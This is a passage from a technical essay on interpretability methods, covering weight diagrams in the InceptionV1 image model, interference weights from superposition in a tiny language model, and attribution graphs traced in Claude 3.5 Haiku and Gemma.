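The path through u₁ contributes 1 × 1 and the path through u₂ contributes −1 × 1, so the expanded weight from h to y is 1 − 1 = 0. Yet h completely determines y:

| h | u₁ | u₂ | y | y with the ReLUs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
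| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The boundary detectors in InceptionV1 have this problem. They respond to a change from fine to smooth texture in either direction, so they combine high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. Let p and q be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, and let y be the boundary detector's activation. Raising p from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1 if q is 0, but lowers y from 1 to 0 if q is 1. Fine texture on the left can therefore either excite or inhibit the boundary detector, and the expanded weight from p to y is zero.

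*Visualizing Weights* gives an example involving a boundary detector called mixed3b 345. One channel two layers earlier strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed into the boundary detector, but this influence almost disappears from the expanded weights. A reader who saw only the expanded weights could conclude that the two channels are unconnected.

Thinking of an expanded weight as an average explains the cancellation. If every intermediate unit in the example were on with the same probability, the average gradient of y with respect to h would be that probability times the expanded weight. This average can be zero because h has no effect on y, or because two strong effects in opposite directions cancel.

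Expanded weights can also show a connection that never has any effect. If u = ReLU(h − 10) and y = u, the expanded weight from h to y is 1, but h doesn't affect y as long as h stays below 10.

Voss and colleagues suggest several ways to investigate such cases. One is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between the two channels, which would be 1 in the boundary example. Another is to take the gradient on a particular image, which would be 1 or −1 for p, depending on which side has more fine texture. A third is to collect gradients over many images and sort them into a few typical cases. The last two methods recover the missing connection but make the picture depend on the chosen images, so it shows attributions.

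### Curve detectors written by hand

Someone who has understood a weight diagram correctly should be able to build a working network from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this with the curve detectors. This is the strongest check anyone has made of the weight diagrams described here.

Judging whether a copy is good requires a careful description of the original. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) provides one for ten channels in a single layer of InceptionV1. The researchers drew artificial curves of varying orientation and radius and plotted how strongly each channel responded. Each channel responded most strongly to one orientation, and its response faded gradually as the curve rotated away from that orientation. The channels responded to a wide range of radii, and even weakly to straight edges. Some simple drawings produced activations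 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Brightness, texture and colour made little difference.

The researchers then traced how the network builds these channels. Early layers detect edges and lines, later ones combine them into rough curve detectors, and the rough detectors feed the full ones through grids like the one sketched above. In *Curve Circuits*, they used their understanding of this algorithm to set all the weights of a small network by hand, without copying the trained values. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, the circuit they had reverse-engineered has about 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of InceptionV1's total.

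They tested the trained and hand-written channels on artificial curves with various radii and orientations, and found that the hand-written ones approximated the trained ones. Olah and colleagues also describe the match as significant but not exact. Nanda says that inserting the hand-written channels into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" recovered its original performance, but he gives no figure.

This is good evidence that the algorithm in the diagram is enough to detect curves. If the researchers had misread the weights badly, a network built from their reading would probably not have responded to curves at the right orientations.

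The agreement between the copy and the original is weaker evidence that the trained network contains nothing else. Like the two small networks compared earlier, they could agree on every tested input and still have different connections. The artificial curves varied in only two respects, while photographs vary in many more. Nanda lists building hand-coded curve detectors that handle colour as an open problem, which suggests that the hand-written version tolerates less variation than the trained channels do.

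The trained channels are also fragile in a way that a tidy copy might not be. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a channel's activation by several standard deviations. Predicting how InceptionV1 responds to a deliberately misleading image requires knowing where this fragility comes from, and a circuit that captures only the main algorithm may leave that out.

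Nanda also suggests testing the claimed algorithm with causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations that should make no difference if their explanation is right, and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same. He expects this to be harder for images than for text, because precisely controlled images are much harder to create.

Curve detectors are also unusually easy to study. They are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels, anyone can draw a curve with a chosen radius, and the detectors are rotated versions of one another. These advantages are weaker or absent for a channel that detects dog heads, although Olah and colleagues suggest testing one with a 3D model seen from different angles.

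### Where do the labels come from?

One objection to weight diagrams is that the labels at either end of each grid are displays of activations. The grid may be exactly right, but a claim like "window detectors excite the car detector from above" also depends on one channel detecting windows and the other detecting cars. Synthesised images are unreliable guides to how a channel responds to ordinary photographs, so a diagram labelled with them can misidentify what its channels detect.

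A wrong label doesn't make the weight wrong, though. If the supposed window channel actually responds to any shiny rectangle, researchers can replace the label and keep the grid. The corrected diagram then explains why shiny rectangles might make the network detect cars.

The weights can also help test the labels. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves, and three of these arguments depend on circuits. The incoming weights implement a method for finding curves, later channels for circles and spirals use the detectors as one would expect, and the hand-written version of the detectors works. A mislabeled channel would probably fail at least one of these tests.

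In the early layers, researchers can also derive some labels from the weights. First-layer weights connect directly to colours, so researchers can interpret them without displaying activations. They can then work out what the second layer computes, and then the third. *Curve Detectors* gives the short distance to the input as one reason for studying curve detectors. In deeper layers, the number of paths grows quickly and the errors from ignoring ReLUs add up, so this approach becomes impractical and researchers have to rely much more on activations.

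The objection is hardest to answer when the channels may be the wrong things to label. A diagram can use any directions as its nodes, since the weight between directions **n₁** and **n₂** is **n₁**W**n₂**ᵀ. Suppose two channels each feed a different channel in the next layer with weight 1, so the diagram has two edges. Describing the later layer by the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead gives four edges, three with weight 0.71 and one with weight −0.71. Both diagrams correctly describe the same network, but they look like different circuits.

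A diagram could show InceptionV1's curve detectors as ten nodes, a larger number of narrower ones, or a single node with several dimensions, depending on the method used to find the features. The ten curve detector channels leave gaps in the range of orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders find additional curve features in these gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that such features still divide up one continuous quantity. Its method uses blocks, which are groups of directions that work together as a single feature, and one block covers curves of all orientations.

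The single block may also explain why some earlier curve detectors respond to a curve and, more weakly, to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. A drawing of channels doesn't explain the weaker response. *Structuring Sparsity* finds a component in the block that repeats every 180 degrees, and argues that these channels read from it.

The objection is correct that weights alone don't determine which nodes to draw, but any diagram of a network has this problem, including one made from activations. A weight diagram at least shows how the chosen nodes connect, and someone who chooses different nodes can calculate the new connections from the same weights.

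### The weights that nobody draws

A readable diagram also leaves out most of the weights. Researchers usually draw the largest ones and stop somewhere in the long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much these small weights contribute to the explanation, and Olah and colleagues say the same about many of the small weights that feed into curve detectors.

Many small weights can together contribute more than a few large ones. Suppose a channel has five inputs with weight 1 and 400 inputs with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and every input has an activation of 1. The five large weights contribute 5. If the small weights have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 1 in either direction (0.05 × √400). If they are all positive, they contribute 20. The effect of the small weights therefore depends on their signs and on which inputs are active together,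 which a drawing of the five largest weights doesn't show.

Superposition makes this a practical problem because it can spread a feature across many channels. Suppose a car feature adds 0.1 to each of 100 channels that mostly respond to other things, and a later unit has a weight of 0.1 on each of them. The feature then adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the unit's sum, as much as a single channel that responds only to cars, with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1. If the unit also has a dozen weights of 0.5 on other channels, a diagram of its 12 largest connections will omit all 100 connections that carry the car feature.

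Factorising the weights takes all of them into account, including the small ones, and a few groups often explain much of the variation. But a method that minimises the overall error mainly fits the large weights, so it can miss a faint pattern. Researchers have also found large weights in language models that serve no purpose, so a weight's size doesn't always show its importance.

Experiments that delete connections provide some reassurance. Andrade (2025) describes a procedure for AlexNet that scores each connection by its estimated contribution to one category, such as a breed of dog, removes the connections with the lowest scores, and tests the remaining circuit on new images. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies this approach to all 1,000 categories and reports that a median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of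 the unpruned score on a measure of how well a circuit performs the original unit's function.

A small part of the network can therefore provide most of what is needed to recognise one category. This doesn't justify ignoring small weights in general, because the procedure ranks connections by estimated contribution, not by weight. It can keep a small weight on a very active channel and remove a large weight on an inactive one. Different categories may also need a different 5%, so a connection that is useless for recognising one breed of dog could be essential for recognising a bus.

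More recently, researchers have often chosen the edges in diagrams of vision circuits by a similar kind of score. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) shows networks of channels in ResNet50, another image classifier, with feature-like labels and lines of varying thickness. The drawings look much like those in *Visualizing Weights*, but line thickness represents a sensitivity score between two units, and the set of circuits depends on the image the user starts from. A thick line in such a diagram doesn't necessarily mean a large weight, and units with no line between them may still be connected by a nonzero weight.

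## When does a large weight in a diagram mean nothing?

In a network that uses superposition, a large weight can be a side effect of how the network stores its features. This can mislead readers of weight diagrams, most of which show only the largest weights because these seem the most likely to matter. Finding the right features doesn't solve the problem, because superposition makes the connections between features overlap too.

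### How a narrow space creates connections

The parts of a language model pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). As before, **d** is what an earlier feature adds to this stream and **e** is what a later feature responds to. Researchers call their product, **d** · **e**, a virtual weight because it isn't stored in the model's file and they have to calculate it.

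To get all the virtual weights between n earlier features and n later ones, put the **d** vectors in the rows of a matrix D and the **e** vectors in the columns of a matrix E. Then

V = D × E.

V has n² entries, but if the residual stream has only m dimensions, at most m rows of V can be linearly independent. The rest are linear combinations of those rows.

Suppose that m is 2 and that the model has three features, for French, Python code and medicine. Each should activate only its own counterpart in a later layer. French adds (1, 0), Python adds (0, 1) and medicine adds (0.6, 0.8), and each counterpart responds to the same vector that its partner adds. The virtual weights are:

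| Earlier feature | Later French | Later Python | Later medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Python | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Medicine | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

French and medicine are unrelated, but the weight between them is 0.6 because their vectors aren't at right angles. The ideal table would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. That table has three independent rows, so no choice of vectors in two dimensions can produce it.

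The model can still work well. Suppose each later feature subtracts 0.8 from its sum before a ReLU. If only French is active, with an activation of 1, the three sums are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the outputs are 0.2, 0 and 0. The other two features also activate only their own counterparts. The unwanted weights have no effect as long as no two of the topics occur together. But if French and Python are both active, the sum for medicine is 1.4, and the later medicine feature wrongly activates at 0.6. Virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful are called interference weights.

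A similar calculation applies when a weight matrix connects two layers that both use superposition. According to *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, the interference between two connections equals the overlap between their source features multiplied by the overlap between their target features. If "wheel" overlaps with "clock face" by 0.5 and "car" overlaps with "kitchen" by 0.4, storing a weight of 1 from wheel to car also creates a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from clock face to kitchen. The notes add that overlapping weights sometimes seem to help each other, whereas overlap between features always seems harmful.

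### Interference in toy models

It is hard to identify interference weights in a real network, because nobody knows which connections the network needs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied small artificial networks in which the answer is known. The simplest one squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

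where x contains the input features, W is a matrix with 20 rows and 100 columns, and b contains constants. The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. Each output only has to copy its own input, so the task calls for 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights.

The paper considers two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between U and the weights that a larger network would have if it didn't need to squeeze its features together. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone doesn't increase the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

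Two copies of the network trained from different random starts both had clearly positive useful weights, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly, but the interference weights still differed.

One cannot simply ignore the small weights, because useful weights are not always larger than interference weights. Olah and colleagues point to a real one-layer language model in which the useful and interference weights of a feature for base64 (a way of writing files as text) overlap in size. They reproduced this overlap with a second toy network, which stores 128 features in 16 dimensions and has to imitate a sparse set of random connections. They had to search somewhat for suitable settings, and the pattern did not last when they trained the network fully. The toy network therefore shows that interference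 can produce such an overlap, but is weak evidence about how often it does.

Another of their toy networks has two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets are never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because nothing in training pushes a weight toward zero when its two features are never active together.

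Removing each weight in turn and measuring the loss takes too much computation for a large model, since 10 million features would form 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues tried ranking the weights in ways that need less computation, such as by size, average contribution, or how often they have an effect. These rankings looked much more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect they preserved than by how many useful weights they found. The researchers describe this work as very preliminary.

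They also added up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and that sum may differ from the effect of removing many at once. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests joint removal on a toy network with 128 × 128 virtual weights by keeping only the highest-ranked weights and measuring the loss. With a learned ranking, the reduced network had a lower loss than the full one, so the interference weights in this toy network were also harmful as a group.

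### A language model as 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a trained language model small enough to examine thoroughly. It has one layer, about 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. Its vocabulary contains 4,096 tokens, and it can read 1,024 tokens at a time. The researchers replaced the units in its middle with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and calculated the virtual weights between everything that interacts directly:

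| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to next-token score | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to next-token score | 16.8 |
| Input to next-token score, through attention | 83.9 |
| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| Input to input, setting how much one token attends to another | 104.9 |

Here an input is either one of the 4,096 tokens or one of the 1,024 positions. The three kinds that involve attention are larger because the model has four attention heads, each with its own set. The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the original model's parameter count. This version of the model gives exactly the same outputs as the original if you add back the transcoder's error.

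When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it predicts "E" after "IN", though no single path through the model ranks "E" first. The path straight from the input gives its biggest boost to " Mrs", the path through attention to "ely", and the path through the middle units to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that scores fairly high on all three.

The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a next-token score is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of such weights to find out what they do.

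Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions change when one removes the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's score, it is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source, p is the probability that the model gives the target token, and E means the average over a large body of text. For a weight that leads to a feature or to attention, the researchers first estimate its contributions to all the token scores. They then take half the variance of these contributions under the model's predicted probabilities, averaged over the text.

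The factor p(1 − p) explains why a large weight can have little effect. Suppose a source with an activation of 1 has a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.001. On that input, the formula gives ½ × 4 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 gives 0.105, about 50 times as much. The larger weight has little effect because the rest of the model already gives its target token a probability near zero.

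Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For weights that lead directly to a token's score, the exact formula is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + s·w·c],

where c is 1 if the target token really does come next and 0 if it doesn't. In the second case above, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when the target is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when it is wrong. If the target is correct 30% of the time, the average is +0.09, so the weight is helpful.

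For the weight from "IN" to "utions", c is always 0. Since w is positive, the number inside the logarithm is always less than 1, so the helpfulness is negative. The model would predict its training data slightly better without this weight.

Superposition explains how the weight can survive training. The weight is the product of two vectors that also determine thousands of other connections, so changing it would disturb them. The change would also achieve little, because the weight's effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". If the weight were a separate parameter that started at zero, every occurrence of "IN" would push it slightly down, never up.

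Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list. "T" comes first, "E" second, and the other top tokens are capital letters that could plausibly continue a word. Ranking by size is much less selective, because a typical virtual weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest one, while a typical effectiveness is only a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

### Large weights that matter, and some that cancel out

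Ranking weights by size works well for some features, such as one that responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights point to the Chinese full stop and fragments of the codes computers use for Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". These large weights are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness instead hardly changes the list.

One feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, but some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top. A weight with high effectiveness changes the predictions but does not necessarily improve them.

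Another feature responds strongly to line breaks in blocks of code that list similar declarations, and only weakly to some other blank characters. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, so a diagram of those weights would suggest that the feature detects where a token is. The weight from the line-break token is one of many weak positive weights, and the feature's strongest negative weights come from tokens for other kinds of blank space.

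The position weights have very little effect because information about position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two paths nearly cancel. When the direct input from position rises by 1, the input through attention falls by about 0.99. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. Two strong paths can also cancel in an image network, but there the expanded weight shows their sum and hides the connection. Here the paths appear in separate diagrams, so a reader who sees only one diagram will think position is important.

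The actual mechanism depends on attention and inhibition. Attention adds to the feature's input when the surrounding text contains code, such as "public" or ");". It adds about as much at blank spaces as at line breaks. But blank-space tokens have negative weights to the feature, so it needs much more input to activate there and mostly activates at line breaks. Ranking the weights by effectiveness or helpfulness puts these negative weights and the line-break weight at the top.

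### How many weights can one remove?

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six kinds of connection to see whether these examples are typical. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. For each kind of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

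They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

Guessing evenly among all 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and the full model has a loss of 3.38. Removing 85% of the weights erases only about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level of removal.

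But even then, 50 million weights remain, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nobody could read a diagram with that many connections, and this is one of the simplest language models researchers study. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has, made the loss much worse.

A better ranking probably wouldn't solve the problem. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, although some of these values were too small to distinguish from zero. But Turner and colleagues estimate that just 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates add up the weights' individual effects, so the actual effect of removing the rest together could be different. Someone would also have to measure the helpfulness of all 331 million weights to know which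 ones to keep.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the remaining problem is the use of tokens and features as the diagram's nodes. For example, suppose that 1,000 tokens that end words each make 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely. A diagram with only token nodes needs a million connections to show this. If it also has a node for each group, it needs 2,000 connections to link the tokens to their groups and one to link the two groups. The researchers expect that better nodes would make the diagram more readable than a better way of removing weights would. They haven't found such nodes, so nobody knows how sparse this model's diagram could become. Methods that split up a network's parameters also produce virtual weights, and the researchers expect similar interference there.

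Errors in the transcoder's features can't explain all of the interference. Some of those features are polysemantic, but the weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens and doesn't involve the transcoder. It is unclear how far the percentages apply to other models, because this one is tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, members of the same team had earlier seen many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence for it.

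Effectiveness and helpfulness also depend on the text used to measure them. Both would be zero for the −3 in the earlier network y = ReLU(2a − 3b), because that weight affects the output only on inputs outside the data. A weight called interference therefore has no useful role on the data, but it may still affect the output on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. They think researchers can quite likely ignore these weights when studying whether a model's aims are safe, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

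### Describing features from their weights

In larger models, a cheaper way to reduce interference is to adjust each virtual weight according to how often and how strongly its two features are active together. *Circuit Insights* objects that the adjusted weights often differ substantially from the original ones and depend on the data set. Its WeightLens method instead uses only the virtual weights that are unusually large for a given feature. It describes the feature in three steps:

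1. It compares the feature's **e** vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and picks the tokens whose weights are at least 4 to 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model.
2. It finds features in earlier layers whose virtual weights to this feature are at least 3 standard deviations from the average, and adds the tokens from their descriptions to the list.
3. It runs the model on each of these tokens alone, and keeps only those that activate the feature.

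The result is a list of tokens, such as different forms of one word. The method doesn't need a collection of example texts or a second language model to write descriptions. It still needs activations for the third step, so it doesn't rely on weights alone.

WeightLens found descriptions for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers compared its descriptions for Gemma with two sets that other language models had written from strongly activating examples. One set came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features, and the other from a method called MaxAct*. These are averages over the ten layers they report, on scales where higher is better:

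| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written to fit the description activates the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary text that fits the description activates the feature | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| The feature activates only on text that fits the description | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Changing the feature changes the output as the description implies | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

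The tokens that WeightLens lists for a feature activate it well, but the list often omits other inputs that activate it. The comparison appears to cover only features for which WeightLens found a description, and these are probably the easier ones. Descriptions based on examples also do badly on the features where WeightLens fails. None of the methods predicts a feature's effect on the output well. The researchers say this is partly because other features can compensate when one changes.

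Interference limits the method. For the Gemma feature that responds to "all", the largest token weights come from "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. One of the strongest connections to a feature for insects that live on plants comes from a feature for lists of frequently asked questions. Even outlier weights can therefore be noise, and the third step is needed to remove the noisy ones. Without it, wrong tokens would pass from the descriptions of early features to those of later ones, and the errors would build up.

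It is unclear how many of the failures are due to interference. Many features, especially in the middle layers, respond to a word only in a particular context, so a list of tokens couldn't describe them even if every virtual weight were useful.

The third step can also discard a connection that matters. One Gemma feature responds to code that uses a plotting library and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Those words don't activate the later feature on their own, so WeightLens leaves them out and describes it by the unrelated word "receptor", which does activate the feature. The connection might be useful in plotting code, but checking this requires running the model on such code. Difficulties like this led researchers to draw graphs for one prompt at a time.

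## Is an attribution graph a wiring diagram?

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the model's next token. It leaves out inactive features, and with them most interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives this omission as the original reason for drawing graphs of single prompts. Many recent graphs follow an Anthropic method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and compares this work to that of neuroscientists producing a "wiring diagram" of the brain. The graph's edges depend on the model's weights, but they hold for one prompt, and most of the nodes belong to a substitute for the model.

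### Building the substitute

A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each token separately with ordinary units. The method replaces only the MLP layers. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

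ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ),

where a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and D(k→ℓ) contains the vectors they add at layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstructed and true outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

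Replacing every MLP layer with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. They also freeze the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its size (normalisation). Finally, they add a correction for the transcoder's error at each layer and token. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes.

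The local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This agreement is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the features are good. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match, because the error nodes would make up the whole difference.

### What the nodes and edges stand for

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the candidates for the next token. Each feature node stands for one feature at one token, so a feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

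edge = (activation of s) × w,

where w adds up every route by which the output of s can reach t without passing through another feature. Some routes run straight along the residual stream, and others go through attention heads.

Suppose a feature for Dallas has an activation of 4, and an attention head at the last token gives the Dallas token 0.5 of its attention. If the head carries the feature's output to a later feature with a weight of 0.6, the edge is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the head gave the Dallas token only 0.05 of its attention on another prompt, and the feature's activation were still 4, the edge between the same two features would be 0.12, even though the model's weights are the same. *DifFRACT* (2026), which draws such graphs for an image generator, likewise notes that links through MLP layers alone are fixed, but frozen attention makes the graphs specific to a prompt.

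With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold, apart from constants. The graph therefore shows more about connections than a display of activations does. For example, the networks y = ReLU(a + b) and y = ReLU(2a) have the same activations when a = b = 1, but the first network's graph has two edges of 1 and the second's has a single edge of 2.

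The advantage disappears for connections to inactive features. The networks y = ReLU(2a − 3b) and y = ReLU(2a) are again an example, if a and b are never both 1 in the data. When a is 1, both graphs contain one edge of 2 from a to y. When b is 1, y is inactive in both networks and has no node. The −3 therefore never appears, and the two networks have identical graphs on all the data. An attribution graph represents the connections between features that are active together, but it can omit a connection whose only effect is to keep a feature inactive.

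### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Because the calculation ignores whether influence is positive or negative, pruning can keep a node that strongly opposes the model's answer, and two paths that cancel each other both count as influential.

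A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, then group features with similar roles into supernodes. Most published diagrams show only these supernodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", one supernode contains three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.

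### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first working out the state, or by having memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues summarise their graph for the prompt with a handful of groups:

```
Dallas, state ---> Texas ---------+
                                  +---> say Austin ---> "Austin"
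capital ---> say a capital -------+
```

The features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent those for "state", excite a group of features related to Texas. Features for the word "capital" excite features that promote the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both excite features that promote "Austin". The full diagram also has edges from both groups straight to the output, which the sketch omits, and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The graph therefore supports both explanations, with a two-step route and a memorised link operating side by side. It also contains a late feature that makes the model less likely to answer "Austin", which the researchers suspect helps regulate confidence.

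The researchers tested the diagram by intervening in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group lowered the activations of the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with words that aren't capitals.

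These results are less independent of the graph than they look. To inhibit a group, the researchers set its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations and fix the altered MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. If the graph has a direct edge from the Dallas group to the Texas group, inhibiting Dallas will therefore almost certainly reduce Texas's activation, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The informative effects are those further along the path, especially the effect on the model's answer.

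Swapping features between prompts gives stronger evidence. The researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and inhibited the Texas features. The model then answered "Sacramento". Random disruption would be very unlikely to produce the chosen state's capital, so the model must be able to use the state features to select a capital. The swap doesn't show how much the ordinary answer, "Austin", depends on that route and how much on the shortcut. For places that aren't US states, the researchers sometimes had to activate the swapped-in features more strongly.

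Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in another model, Gemma 2 2B, using *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for computing and displaying attribution graphs and intervening on their features. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and those of the California features by 10. On a version of the Dallas prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Two of the original researchers took part, so the team was not independent.

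Arora and colleagues, who trace circuits through a model's plain units, provide better evidence that the Texas step isn't an artefact of transcoders. *ADAG* (2026) reports that they found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

### What a missing edge can mean

It is tempting to read two unconnected nodes in such a diagram as two unconnected parts of the model. There are several other possibilities:

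- One of the features was inactive on this prompt, so the graph couldn't include the connection.
- The researchers pruned the edge, or left it out of the simplified diagram.
- The influence runs through other features and appears as a path instead of an edge.
- Two routes between the features have opposite signs and cancel.
- The first feature affects the second by changing where the model attends, which the frozen patterns hide.
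- The transcoder has no feature for an important intermediate step, so that step is part of an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, and the trail ends there.

In the "DAG" graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects the attention patterns, so readers can infer little from the graph about whether the model needs it.

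Inactive features matter when the model's answer depends on them staying off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default on questions, and features for well-known people suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan won't contain the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and including features active on either prompt.

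Error nodes can hide most of what led to a model's response. One test prompt disguised a request for malware by scrambling the letters and capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what activated the refusal features.

### One prompt, hand-made groups

A graph shows the model's behaviour on one prompt, so it can't establish a general mechanism for finding capitals. The same features may have a different effect on other prompts. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. That part of its meaning is irrelevant to naming Austin but could be essential in a prompt about a court case.

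It is also hard to check whether two prompts share a mechanism, because transcoders often divide a concept more finely than researchers would like. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features. Two prompts can therefore have graphs with no features in common even if the model processes them the same way, and researchers can see the shared mechanism only after grouping the features.

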